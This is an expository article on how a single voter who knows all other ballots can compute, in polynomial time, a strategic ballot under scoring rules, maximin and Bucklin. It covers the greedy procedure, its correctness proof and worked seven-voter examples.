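# How one voter can manipulate scoring-rule, maximin and Bucklin elections in polynomial time

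## The voter's problem and the rules

Strategic voting, which voting theorists call manipulation, means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a result one likes better. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and the plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most first places wins. The candidates are x, y and z, and ties go to the earlier letter. One voter puts x first, another puts y first, and the third prefers z to y to x. If the third voter is honest, all three candidates tie and x wins, which is that voter's worst result. If the third voter puts y first instead, y wins.

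That voter only had to look at two first places. When ballots are long and the rule uses every position on them, the best vote is much less obvious. The problem is easiest to define for a single manipulator, a voter who knows the rule and every other ballot and wants a particular candidate, p, to win. For scoring rules, maximin, Bucklin and simplified Bucklin, the same greedy procedure solves it in polynomial time. The manipulator puts p first, then fills the remaining places one by one.

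### The task

The input is the other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the candidate p whom the manipulator wants to elect. Each ballot ranks all the candidates in strict order. The output is either a ballot that makes p win when it is counted with the others, or the answer that no such ballot exists. The manipulator's honest ranking is a valid output if it makes p win.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, posed this as the yes-or-no question of whether some ballot makes the chosen candidate a winner. A manipulator also wants the ballot itself. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, proved that if factoring large integers is hard, there are voting rules for which one can quickly determine whether a winning ballot exists but cannot quickly produce it. They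 designed those rules for the proof. The problem does not arise for the four rules here, because the greedy procedure answers the question by constructing the ballot.

All four rules can leave several candidates tied for the win, so "p wins" can mean either that p wins alone (the unique-winner goal) or that p is among the winners (the co-winner goal). Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind, in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, treat the unique-winner goal as breaking every tie against the manipulator and the co-winner goal as breaking every tie in the manipulator's favour. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider the co-winner goal clearly more natural, while Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, work with unique winners. From here on, the default is the stricter unique-winner goal.

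The assumption that the manipulator knows every other ballot is a strong one. Bartholdi and colleagues defended it on the ground that anyone trying to protect an election should make the most conservative assumptions. This is a good defence of results showing that manipulation is hard, since a voter with less information would hardly find it easier. The defence is weaker for results showing that manipulation is easy, and Dey and colleagues object that full knowledge is unrealistic for algorithms, though reasonable for proving intractability. The polynomial-time results therefore describe what a voter who knows all the other ballots can do.

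### The four rules

Write n for the number of voters, including the manipulator, and m for the number of candidates.

A **scoring rule** fixes a list of points α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ, with α₁ > αₘ so that the ballots can affect the result. A candidate earns αᵢ points from each ballot that ranks it in place i, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The Borda rule uses the points m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0. Under k-approval, each of the top k places earns one point and the rest earn none, so plurality is 1-approval, and the veto rule, which penalises only last places, is (m−1)-approval. Adding a constant to every αᵢ, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change who wins, so Bartholdi and colleagues' version of Borda, with points from m down to 1, is equivalent.

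**Maximin** compares candidates head to head. Let N(x,y), the pairwise count, be the number of ballots that rank x above y. The maximin score of x is the smallest of its pairwise counts against the other candidates, and the highest score wins. Some papers, including one by Dey and colleagues, use the margin N(x,y) − N(y,x) instead of the count. With n strict rankings, the margin is 2N(x,y) − n, so the two versions pick the same winners.

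**Bucklin** proceeds in rounds. In round k, a candidate's count is the number of ballots that rank it in the top k places. The winning round is the smallest k at which some candidate's count reaches a strict majority, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. Under classic Bucklin, the candidate with the largest count in that round wins.

**Simplified Bucklin** has the same winning round as classic Bucklin, but every candidate with a majority in that round wins. The classic winners are therefore always among the simplified winners, so a ballot that makes p the only winner under the simplified rule also does so under the classic rule. A ballot that makes p the only classic winner may still leave p tied with others under the simplified rule.

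In both Bucklin rules, a majority means more than half of all n ballots, including the manipulator's, not just the other voters' n−1 ballots. With five other voters, a candidate needs four top-k appearances rather than three, because the manipulator is the sixth voter. The two thresholds are the same when the number of other voters is even, so a test on such an election will not reveal the mistake of using n−1.

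### An election with seven voters

A small election with four candidates (p, a, b and c) and six voters besides the manipulator is enough to distinguish the four rules.

| Other voters | Ballot, from first to last |
|---|---|
| two voters | p, b, a, c |
| two voters | b, a, c, p |
| one voter | a, p, b, c |
| one voter | a, p, c, b |

The manipulator's true ranking is p, a, b, c. There are n = 7 voters and m = 4 candidates, so a Bucklin majority is four ballots. The election is close, with p, a and b each ranked first by two of the other voters and c by none.

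Suppose first that the manipulator votes honestly. Under Borda with four candidates, places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The other six ballots give p 10 points, a 12, b 11 and c 3. The honest ballot adds 3 to p, 2 to a and 1 to b, so a leads p by one point. Under maximin, p's worst opponent is a, since only three of the seven voters prefer p to a, and a's worst opponent is b, since only three prefer a to b. Under Bucklin, no candidate has four first places, but by round two p and a are each in the top two on five ballots, and b is on four.

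| Rule | p | a | b | c | Winners if the manipulator is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points) | 13 | 14 | 12 | 3 | a |
| Maximin (smallest pairwise count) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | p and a |
| Classic Bucklin (top-two appearances) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | p and a |
| Simplified Bucklin (top-two appearances) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | p, a and b |

The honest ballot misses the default goal under all four rules. It also misses the co-winner goal under Borda but meets it under the other three, where a manipulator who could count on favorable tie-breaking would not need to vote dishonestly.

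### Why not try every ballot?

With four candidates there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible ballots. The manipulator can count the election with each one in turn and stop at the first that works. If none works, no winning ballot exists. This method is correct for any voting rule.

Trying every possible ballot fails because the number of ballots, m! for m candidates, grows extremely fast. Ten candidates allow 3,628,800 ballots, which a computer can check easily. Twenty allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 77 years to check at a billion ballots a second. Twenty-five would take nearly half a billion years at the same rate.

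If the number of candidates m is small and fixed, the search through all m! ballots takes polynomial time and is usually easy in practice. The number of ballots to try is constant, and counting the election for each one takes time polynomial in the number of voters. Bartholdi and colleagues state this for any rule with an efficient count, and they allow the number of candidates to grow a little, as long as m! stays below some fixed power of the number of voters. In a mayoral election with five candidates, for example, one manipulator faces no computational obstacle under any ordinary rule. The difficulty of manipulation is an interesting question only when there may be many candidates. Obraztsova and colleagues give the example of software agents voting on a joint plan of action, where every possible plan is a candidate.

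Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. It is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The manipulator's problem is in NP for every rule whose votes can be counted efficiently, because a ballot that makes p win is the evidence, and one can check it by adding it to the others and counting. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that any NP problem can be translated into any of them in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A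 polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them, but nobody has found one.

Whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open as of December 2026. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It was, roughly, the conjecture that satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true, a standard NP-complete problem) requires exponential time. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so the refutation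 has no practical effect.

### Difficulty as a protection

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved the impossibility theorem that led people to want manipulation to be difficult. If a rule always names a single winner without using chance, and voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, then either one fixed voter dictates the result, or some candidate can never win, or some voter can gain by misreporting their ranking in at least one election.

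Conitzer and Walsh give three reasons to worry about strategic voting, though they acknowledge the argument that democrats need not. A candidate whom most voters like may lose because each of them expects the others not to vote for it, and afterwards nobody can tell from the ballots how popular that candidate was. Badly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones. The effort spent working out a strategic ballot is wasted from everybody's point of view, even if all voters are equally good at it.

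Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, but did not address how hard it is to find a lie that works. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that this difficulty might be a defence. A rule open to manipulation in principle could still be safe in practice if working out the right ballot takes too much computation, even for a voter with free and perfect information. They compared this to cryptography, where authorised deciphering should be easy and unauthorised deciphering hard. Likewise, a good voting rule should make it easy to determine the winner and hard to work out how to cheat. They also found such a rule, a variant of a method used in chess tournaments, for which the manipulation problem is NP-complete even with one manipulator.

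However, the same paper presents the greedy procedure and proves that it can manipulate plurality, Borda, maximin and several other rules in polynomial time. The paper does not list Bucklin, but Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues later proved that manipulating it is also in P, even for a group of voters acting together. Computational difficulty therefore does not protect these rules, at least against a single voter who knows all the other votes.

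NP-completeness describes only the worst-case difficulty of manipulation. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that real elections might have enough structure to make manipulation easy, or that good rules of thumb might exist. They responded that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too, since it guarantees that some elections are manipulable but does not establish how many. For rules that are easy to manipulate, the polynomial bound holds for every election.

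### From electing p to improving the result

The manipulator in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would accept any result they prefer to the one their honest ballot would produce, whereas the manipulator here is trying to elect a particular candidate p. An algorithm for electing a given candidate also handles the first case, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, because the voter can run it once for each candidate they prefer to the honest winner.

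The manipulator first finds the candidate w who wins if they vote honestly. Only candidates they truly rank above w would be an improvement. The manipulator runs the algorithm with each of these candidates as p, starting from the top of their true ranking, and stops at the first success. That run gives the best result the manipulator can get and a ballot that achieves it. If every run fails, no ballot does better than the honest one. There are at most m−1 runs, so the whole search takes polynomial time if one run does.

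Conversely, an algorithm that finds the best attainable result also determines whether the manipulator's favourite can win, which is the original problem with the favourite as p. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to a factor of about m.

"The winner w" assumes a single winner, so ties must be broken. The simplest way is to use the same fixed order of the candidates in every run. Suppose that ties in the seven-voter election go against the manipulator, so that the tied candidate lowest in the true ranking p, a, b, c wins. Then the honest ballot elects a under Borda, maximin and classic Bucklin. Only p is above a in the true ranking, so a single run for p settles whether the manipulator can do better. Under simplified Bucklin, the honest ballot produces a three-way tie, which b wins, so there are two candidates to try, p and then a. In the run for a, a tie between a and p counts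 as a success because a wins it, but a tie between a and b doesn't, because b wins it.

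## The greedy procedure and the proof that it works

Bartholdi and colleagues called their algorithm Greedy-Manipulation. It applies to voting rules that give every candidate a score and elect whoever has the highest. It has five steps, and the manipulator never has to change a place on the ballot after filling it.

1. Put p first and compute p's score. Call this score T.
2. Go to the next empty place. For each candidate not yet on the ballot, compute the score it would finish with if it stood in this place and all the other unplaced candidates stood somewhere below it.
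3. If any of these scores is strictly less than T, put a candidate with such a score in the place. If there are several, any of them will do.
4. If none of the scores is strictly less than T, stop. No ballot makes p the only winner.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ballot is full. The finished ballot makes p the only winner.

These steps are for the unique-winner goal. For the co-winner goal, steps 3 and 4 use "at most T" instead of "strictly less than T". A place that passes the check for a rival is a safe position for that rival.

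In *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, Singh and de Raaij (2026) run the procedure under Llull's rule, which gives a candidate one point for every opponent it beats head to head. There are five candidates and four other voters. One votes p, b, c, d, e; another votes b, p, d, e, c; and the other two vote e, c, b, p, d. Once the manipulator has put p first, p beats c, d and e but loses to b, so T = 3. For each place on the manipulator's ballot, the table gives the points that each unplaced candidate would finish with if put there.

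| Place | b | c | d | e | Manipulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | c |
| 3 | 3 | placed | 1 | 3 | d |
| 4 | 3 | placed | placed | 2 | e |
| 5 | 2 | placed | placed | placed | b |

In second place, b would beat everybody. In third or fourth place it would tie with p, but p must be the unique winner. b stops beating e and falls to two points only in last place, where e is above it. e is also unsafe in second and third place, but is safe in fourth because d is now above it. The finished ballot is p, c, d, e, b, which gives p three points and nobody else more than two.

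### What the score has to satisfy

Step 2 requires a candidate's final score while part of the ballot is still empty, but under many rules that score is not yet determined. Bartholdi and colleagues state two conditions under which it is determined and the whole procedure is correct. In both conditions, the other voters' ballots stay fixed and only the manipulator's varies.

A score is *responsive* if the candidates with the highest score are the winners. It is *monotone* if, for any candidate x and any two ballots P and P′ the manipulator could cast, x's score with P′ is at most its score with P whenever everyone below x on P′ is also below x on P.

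Responsiveness alone excludes no voting rule, because we can always give each winner a score of 1 and each loser a score of 0. Monotonicity excludes most such artificial scores, because it implies that x's score depends only on which candidates are below x, not on how the candidates below or above x are ordered.

Conitzer and Walsh explain why the order of the candidates below b doesn't affect b's score. Suppose the manipulator has placed p and c, is considering b for third place, and still has d and e to place. The ballot could end b, d, e or b, e, d. The same two candidates are below b either way, so by monotonicity b's score cannot rise when we switch from either ending to the other, and the two scores must be equal. The manipulator can therefore put the remaining candidates in any order, count the votes, and read off b's score.

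So with the other ballots fixed, we can write S(x, B) for the score of candidate x when B is the set of candidates below it on the manipulator's ballot. In step 1, B contains all of p's rivals, so p's final score T is known immediately. In step 2, B contains all the unplaced candidates except x.

This also gives some intuition for why the manipulator never has to backtrack. Placing a safe rival removes it from the set below each remaining candidate, so the remaining candidates' scores can only fall or stay the same. A rival that is safe in one place is therefore safe in every later place, and the manipulator can pick any safe candidate at each step.

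### The proof

The easy half of the proof is showing that any ballot the procedure completes makes p the sole winner. When the manipulator places a rival x, the candidates still unplaced are exactly the ones that end up below x, so the score computed for x in step 2 is its final score. When the ballot is complete, every rival therefore has a score below T, and p has T.

The other half of the proof shows that the procedure always finds a winning ballot when one exists. Suppose the procedure stops early even though some ballot W makes p the only winner. Let U be the set of candidates still unplaced when it stops, and let u be the member of U ranked highest on W. We can compare u's score on W with the score u would have had in the position where the procedure stopped.

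On W, every other member of U is below u, possibly along with some further candidates. In the place where the procedure stopped, only the other members of U would have been below u. That set is no larger, so by monotonicity u's score there would have been at most its score on W. Next, because W makes p the only winner, u scores strictly less than p on W. Finally, p's score on W is at most T, since no ballot has more candidates below p than one that puts p first. Putting the three comparisons together:

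S(u, U without u) ≤ u's score on W < p's score on W ≤ T

So u would have scored strictly less than T in the next place, which means the procedure could have safely put u there and should not have stopped. This contradiction shows that W cannot exist.

For the co-winner goal, W only has to make p one of the winners, so the strict inequality in the middle becomes "at most". It follows that u would have scored at most T, which the co-winner version of step 3 accepts. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Singh and de Raaij prove the unique-winner version. *Ties Matter*, by Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, points out that Bartholdi and colleagues aimed only to get p among the winners.

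The same argument covers ties broken by a fixed order of the candidates. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon give the necessary change to step 3: a rival that would win a tie against p must score less than T, while a rival that would lose the tie may score up to T.

### What a failed run proves

A successful ballot is its own evidence. When the procedure fails, the unplaced candidates provide evidence of a similar kind.

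Suppose a Borda election has four candidates and two other voters, who vote a, p, b, c and b, c, a, p. These votes give a and b four points each, and p and c two points each. The manipulator puts p first, which brings p's score to T = 5. Second place is worth two points, which would bring a or b to six but c only to four, so c goes there. Third place is worth one point, which would bring either a or b to five. That is not strictly less than T, so the procedure stops with a and b unplaced.

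Either a or b would be harmless in last place, but they cannot both be last. Whichever the manipulator ranks higher gets at least one point from that ballot and finishes with at least five points. Since p can never have more than five, p cannot win alone.

In general, let U be the set of candidates still unplaced when the procedure stops. Every u in U satisfies S(u, U without u) ≥ T, because otherwise the manipulator could have placed it. On any ballot, the highest-ranked member of U has the rest of U below it, so it scores at least T. Since p scores at most T, p is not the unique winner. For the co-winner goal, the procedure stops only if S(u, U without u) is strictly greater than T for every u in U, so the highest-ranked member of U beats p.

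Anyone can therefore check a negative answer from the manipulator's program without rerunning the program. They only need to compute T and one score for each member of U, which is at most m scores in all.

The set U also doesn't depend on the manipulator's choices along the way. Suppose one run stops with U unplaced, and another run makes different choices. If the second run placed any members of U, then when it placed the first one, u, the rest of U would still be unplaced and so would end up below u. But then u's score would be at least S(u, U without u), which is too high. So the second run cannot place any member of U, and it must fail as well. The same reasoning with the runs exchanged shows that both leave the same candidates unplaced. In the Borda example, the leftover set shows that a and b jointly keep p from winning and that c plays no part.

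### How much work it takes

The procedure considers m−1 candidates for second place, m−2 for third place, and so on down to one for last place. Including the single computation of T, it computes at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 scores. Bartholdi and colleagues use the looser bound of about m². This gives their corollary that a single voter can manipulate a rule in polynomial time if the rule meets both conditions and its score takes polynomial time to compute.

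With 20 candidates, that is at most 191 scores. Even a program that recounts a 1,000-voter Borda election from scratch for each score would read only about 3.8 million ballot entries, which takes a fraction of a second. A faster program keeps the totals from the other ballots and adds only the manipulator's contribution, and each of the four rules allows further shortcuts.

### Testing another rule

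By the theorem, the procedure also works for any other voting rule whose winners are the candidates with the highest value of some score, if that score is quick to compute and meets two conditions when the other ballots are fixed. A candidate's score must depend only on the set of candidates below it on the manipulator's ballot, and enlarging that set must never lower the score.

All four rules pass, as does Llull's rule. For the Bucklin rules, a candidate's own round is the smallest k for which more than half of all the ballots rank it in the top k places. The winning round is the earliest of these rounds.

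| Rule | Score of candidate x | What happens if more candidates are below x |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | x's total points | x is in a higher place, which is never worth less |
| Maximin | x's smallest pairwise count | some pairwise counts rise by one and none fall |
| Simplified Bucklin | x's own round, where earlier is better | x reaches a majority in the same round or earlier |
| Classic Bucklin | x's own round, then x's count in that round | x reaches a majority earlier, or in the same round with at least as many ballots |
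| Llull | number of opponents x beats | x wins all the same contests and perhaps more |

For classic Bucklin, the score is a pair made up of the candidate's own round and the count, and the count matters only between candidates with the same own round. The proof still holds because it depends only on which of two scores is higher.

Bartholdi and colleagues note that any increasing function of scores that pass, such as a positive weighted sum, will pass too. If no term in the sum rises when the set below x shrinks, the sum doesn't rise either. Combining scores in this way therefore doesn't protect a rule from manipulation, however complicated the result. Their deliberately elaborate example adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score (contests won minus contests lost) and two sevenths of the maximin score.

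The proof also covers dictionary-style combinations, in which one score decides and another breaks ties. When the set below x shrinks, either the main score falls, or it stays the same and the tie-breaking score cannot rise, so the combined score never rises. Singh and de Raaij use a simple version to build a fixed tie-breaking order into Borda. They number the candidates from 1 to m and add j/(m+1) to the score of candidate j. This addition is less than one point, so it affects only exact ties, and it doesn't depend on the ballots.

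A rule that passes the test must also be monotone in the everyday sense that moving a winner up on the manipulator's ballot cannot make it lose. Suppose a winner x moves up one place, past y. The set of candidates below x grows, the set below y shrinks, and no other candidate's set changes, so x's score cannot fall and no other score can rise. Any rule that is not monotone in this sense therefore fails the test.

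*Essays on the Complexity of Voting Manipulation* (Obraztsova, 2012) lists plurality with runoff among the rules with the properties that the procedure needs, but the rule fails this check because moving the winner up in a vote can make it lose. Under plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first places go into a final, and the one preferred by more voters wins. Suppose there are 16 voters. Six put x first, five vote z, x, y, four vote y, z, x, and one votes y, x, z. Candidates y and z tie for the second place in the final, and the tie goes to y. In the final, x beats y by 11 votes to 5. If the last voter instead moves x up and votes x, y, z, then z takes y's place in the final and beats x by 9 votes to 7.

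Yet Conitzer and Walsh list plurality with runoff as a rule that one voter can manipulate in polynomial time. If a rule fails the test, this proof doesn't show that the greedy procedure works for it, but some other method may. Some rules that fail are hard to manipulate. In *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, Elkind and Erdélyi (2012) observe that the single transferable vote meets neither condition, and manipulating it is NP-complete. Second-order Copeland, the rule from chess tournaments, fails because a candidate's tie-breaking score changes with the order of the candidates below it. Elkind and Erdélyi also extend the greedy procedure to find a single ballot that succeeds under several rules at once.

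### Mistakes to avoid

The most common mistake is to check that a rival's score is at most T when p has to win alone. In the Borda election with two other voters, this mistake puts rival a in third place and produces the ballot p, c, a, b, which leaves p and a tied at five points each. That ballot is correct if p only needs to be a co-winner, but no ballot makes p the unique winner.

A less obvious mistake is to use a score that depends on places not yet filled. Textbooks usually define a candidate's Bucklin score as its count in the winning round, which can depend on how the manipulator ranks the other candidates. Suppose there are six candidates, and the two other voters vote a, b, p, c, d, e and c, d, e, a, b, p. A majority is two ballots out of three. The manipulator puts p first. If e goes second, nobody has a majority until round three, when p is in the top three on two ballots, so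 p's score is 2. If a goes second instead, a has a majority in round two, so the count ends there and p's score is 1. With this score, T can't be computed in step 1 because it depends on who is placed later. With the score in the table above, p's own round is three and its count is two in both cases.

The choice of score explains two statements in the literature that appear to conflict. Obraztsova writes that neither version of Bucklin has the property the procedure needs, although both are easy to manipulate. Obraztsova and Elkind (2012), in *Optimal Manipulation of Voting Rules*, write that the 1989 algorithm finds a successful ballot for Bucklin whenever one exists. Obraztsova's claim about the missing property holds for the usual score, but the procedure works with the other score.

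Under maximin and other rules based on head-to-head contests, the rival under consideration gains a vote against every candidate not yet on the ballot, because all of them will end up below it. A program that leaves out these votes can underestimate the rival's score and accept an unsafe position. The last place also needs checking, even though only one candidate is left to fill it, because that candidate may have enough support from the other voters to keep p from winning even when ranked last.

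With up to about seven candidates, a program can check the greedy procedure's answer by trying every possible ballot (5,040 for seven). Elections with few voters are the most useful test cases because they produce many ties, and mixing up "at most" and "strictly less" in the code causes errors only when there is a tie.

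## Scoring rules: give the strongest rivals the lowest places

Under a scoring rule, the manipulator's ballot gives each candidate a number of points that depends only on the candidate's place. Write s(x) for the total that candidate x receives from the other n−1 ballots. If the manipulator ranks p first, p finishes with T = s(p) + α₁, and a rival x in place i finishes with s(x) + αᵢ. Place i is safe for x exactly when s(x) + αᵢ < T.

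Place i gives αᵢ points to whichever rival fills it. If any remaining rival is safe there, the one with the smallest total is too. The greedy procedure accepts any safe rival, so the manipulator can always choose the weakest one left. The manipulator can therefore sort the rivals once by total instead of searching step by step.

1. Add up the points that each candidate receives from the other ballots.
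2. Put p first and compute T = s(p) + α₁.
3. Sort the rivals from the smallest total to the largest and put them in places 2 to m in that order. Call the rival in place i rᵢ.
4. Check that s(rᵢ) + αᵢ < T for every i from 2 to m. If every check passes, the ballot makes p the only winner. If any check fails, no ballot does.

For the co-winner goal, step 4 uses "at most T". Rivals with equal totals can go in either order, unless a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties. In that case, a rival that would win a tie against p should go below one that would lose it. Obraztsova and colleagues proved that the problem is still solvable in polynomial time when a random draw breaks ties.

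*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier method, REVERSE, that uses the same ordering for groups of manipulators. It builds their Borda ballots one at a time, each with the favourite first and the others from lowest current score to highest. With one manipulator, REVERSE is exactly the sort above and always gives the right answer, but with two the Borda problem is NP-complete.

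### Why the sorted ballot is enough

The general theorem about the greedy procedure already covers scoring rules, but a direct proof by exchanging candidates shows why the manipulator should rank the strongest rivals lowest.

If a ballot makes p the only winner but does not rank p first, we can move p to the top and shift the candidates it passes down one place each. This cannot lower p's points or raise any other candidate's, so p still wins alone, now with T points.

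Next, suppose two rivals are out of order, with a in place i, b in a lower place j, and s(a) > s(b). We exchange them.

- b now finishes with s(b) + αᵢ, which is less than the s(a) + αᵢ that a had before the exchange. That was less than T.
- a now finishes with s(a) + αⱼ, which is at most the s(a) + αᵢ it had before.

No other candidate's total changes, so p still wins alone. If the manipulator always swaps adjacent rivals that are out of order, each swap removes one out-of-order pair, so the rivals are sorted after at most (m−1)(m−2)/2 swaps. Therefore, if any ballot elects p alone, the sorted ballot does too, and the manipulator needs to check only that one.

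*Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2014) applies the exchange argument to an election that is already over. Suppose x won, and the organisers suspect that one voter lied to stop y from winning. This is possible if the voter could have cast a ballot that ranked x above y and made y win. By the exchange argument, the organisers need to check only the m−1 rankings in which y is directly below x and the other candidates are in increasing order of their totals from the other ballots.

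A counting argument that Obraztsova and colleagues use for random tie-breaking gives a second proof and a short explanation of any failure. Suppose the check fails at place i, so that s(rᵢ) + αᵢ ≥ T. There are m−i+1 rivals from rᵢ to rₘ but only m−i places below place i, so every possible ballot puts at least one of these rivals in place i or higher. That rival earns at least αᵢ points from the ballot and finishes with at least T, the most that p can have.

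The manipulator can make p the only winner exactly when, for every place i from 2 to m, at most m−i rivals x have s(x) ≥ T − αᵢ.

### The seven-voter election under Borda

In the seven-voter election, the honest ballot p, a, b, c elects a by one point. The other six ballots give p 10 points, a 12, b 11 and c 3.

Putting p first gives T = 10 + 3 = 13. The rivals in increasing order are c, b, a, so the sorted ballot is p, c, b, a.

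| Candidate | Total from the other ballots | Place | Points added | Final total | Safe places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 1 | 3 | 13 | |
| c | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| b | 11 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 3, 4 |
| a | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

All three checks pass, and p wins by one point. The manipulator lies by moving a, who would win if the manipulator voted honestly, from second place to last. This takes two points from a and gives them to c, who still can't win.

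None of the manipulator's other 23 possible ballots elects p alone. If p were ranked second or lower, it would finish with at most 12 points, which a already has before the manipulator votes, so p must be first. One more point would bring a level with p, so a must be last. Two more points would bring b level with p, so b must be third, which leaves c second.

The co-winner goal is easier to meet, and five ballots achieve it. The ballot p, c, b, a makes p the sole winner, and the other four leave p in a tie. One of those four, c, p, b, a, ranks p second and ties p, a and b on 12 points.

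In other elections, the sorted ballot is only one of several that work. In the lecture slides *Strategic Manipulation*, Procaccia (2021) runs the greedy procedure on a Borda election in which two voters both vote b, a, c, d and a third wants to elect a. The first two ballots give b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d 0. The procedure rejects b in second place, where b would beat a by 8 points to 7, and in third place, where they would tie on 7. It ends with a, c, d, b, while sorting gives a, d, c, b. Both ballots elect a with 7 points to b's 6. The order of c and d doesn't matter because both have too few points to win.

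The procedure fails if the manipulator in the seven-voter election wants to elect c. Then T = 3 + 3 = 6. The weakest rival is now p, with 10 points, and second place would raise it to 12, so the procedure stops with p, b and a all unplaced. Each of the three already has more than 6 points before the manipulator votes, so even last place is unsafe for them.

### Plurality, veto and k-approval

Conitzer and Walsh call the plurality case trivial, because the manipulator only has to check whether p wins when they put p first. The other approval-style rules are almost as simple. Under k-approval, a rival gains one point if it is among the top k and none otherwise, so its exact place within either group doesn't matter.

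Put p first, so that T = s(p) + 1. The rivals then fall into three groups.

- A rival with more approvals than p from the other ballots already has at least T. If there is even one, p cannot win alone.
- A rival with exactly as many approvals as p is safe only outside the top k.
- A rival with fewer approvals than p is harmless and can go anywhere.

The manipulator must approve k−1 candidates besides p, so p can win alone exactly when, in the other votes, no rival is ahead of p and at least k−1 rivals are behind it. For the co-winner goal, the manipulator can also safely approve rivals level with p, and a rival may be one approval ahead if the manipulator leaves it out of the top k.

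Under plurality, k−1 is zero, so the only condition is that no rival has more first places than p on the other ballots. Under veto, k−1 is m−2, so all the rivals but one must be harmless. This means that no rival may have fewer last places than p on the other ballots, and at most one may have the same number. If there is one, the manipulator puts it last.

The same six ballots give different answers under these rules:

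| Rule | p | a | b | c | Ballots that elect p alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | any with p first |
| 2-approval | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | any with p and c in the top two |
| Veto | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | none |
| Borda | 10 | 12 | 11 | 3 | only p, c, b, a |

Under plurality, the honest ballot is enough to make p win. Under 2-approval, a and b are level with p, so the manipulator must approve p and the one harmless candidate, c. The honest ballot approves a instead of c and produces a tie. Under veto, two of the other voters put p last and none put a last, so p cannot reach a's 6 points however the manipulator votes.

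### How many honest votes the lie replaces

All these lies are easy to find, but some are more powerful than others. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures a lie by how many extra copies of their honest ballot the voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well. For Borda the number is m−2, however many voters there are.

The seven-voter election reaches this limit. With one extra copy of the ballot p, a, b, c, p and a tie at 16 points. With a second copy, p leads by 19 to 18, so the lie is worth two honest votes, which is m−2 for four candidates. The limit holds when p is the manipulator's true favourite because a lie can take at most m−2 points from a rival compared with the honest ballot, by moving it from second place to last. Each extra honest copy gains p at least one point on every rival, so m−2 copies gain at least as much as the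 lie.

Under plurality the number of honest copies needed is about half the number of voters. A voter whose favourite has no chance can help their second choice by voting for it, whereas honest copies only add to the favourite's total. If the top two places earn equal points, as under veto or k-approval with k of at least 2, there is no limit. In the running election under 2-approval, for example, every honest copy approves both p and a, so they stay tied however many copies there are, but a single lie approving c elects p. Berker and colleagues proved that no rule that treats all voters equally and lets every candidate win some election can guarantee a limit below m−2 for every number of voters. By this measure Borda is the best such rule, even though a manipulator can find the lie with one sort.

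### Running time, and points with many digits

Adding up the other ballots takes about nm steps, one for each entry. Sorting the rivals takes about m log m steps and the checks take m−1, so the total is O(nm + m log m). For 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, this means reading about 20,000 ballot entries.

A manipulator who knows each candidate's total score does not need to see the ballots. Lu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* that, under a scoring rule, these totals summarise any set of ballots. The rivals' surpluses, s(x) − s(p), are enough even without the totals, and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) work with them in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*. Place i is safe for a rival if its surplus plus αᵢ is less than α₁. In the Borda example the surpluses are 2 for a, 1 for b and −7 for c.

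The step counts above treat each addition and comparison as one step, which is reasonable for Borda but not for every scoring rule. A rule for 64 candidates might award 2⁶³ points for first place, 2⁶² for second, and so on down to 1. The input gives these numbers in binary, so each has at most 64 digits, even though the largest exceeds nine billion billion. An algorithm that kept a table with one entry for every possible total would be impractical here, because the table grows exponentially with the number of digits.

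Sorting avoids this problem. A total is at most nα₁, so it has about log₂(nα₁) binary digits, and adding or comparing two totals takes time proportional to that length. The running time grows by a factor of log(nα₁) and remains polynomial. Obraztsova and Elkind count the same time per comparison in their algorithm for scoring rules. With 1,000 voters, the totals in this example can have up to 73 binary digits, too many for the 64-bit integers that many programs use by default.

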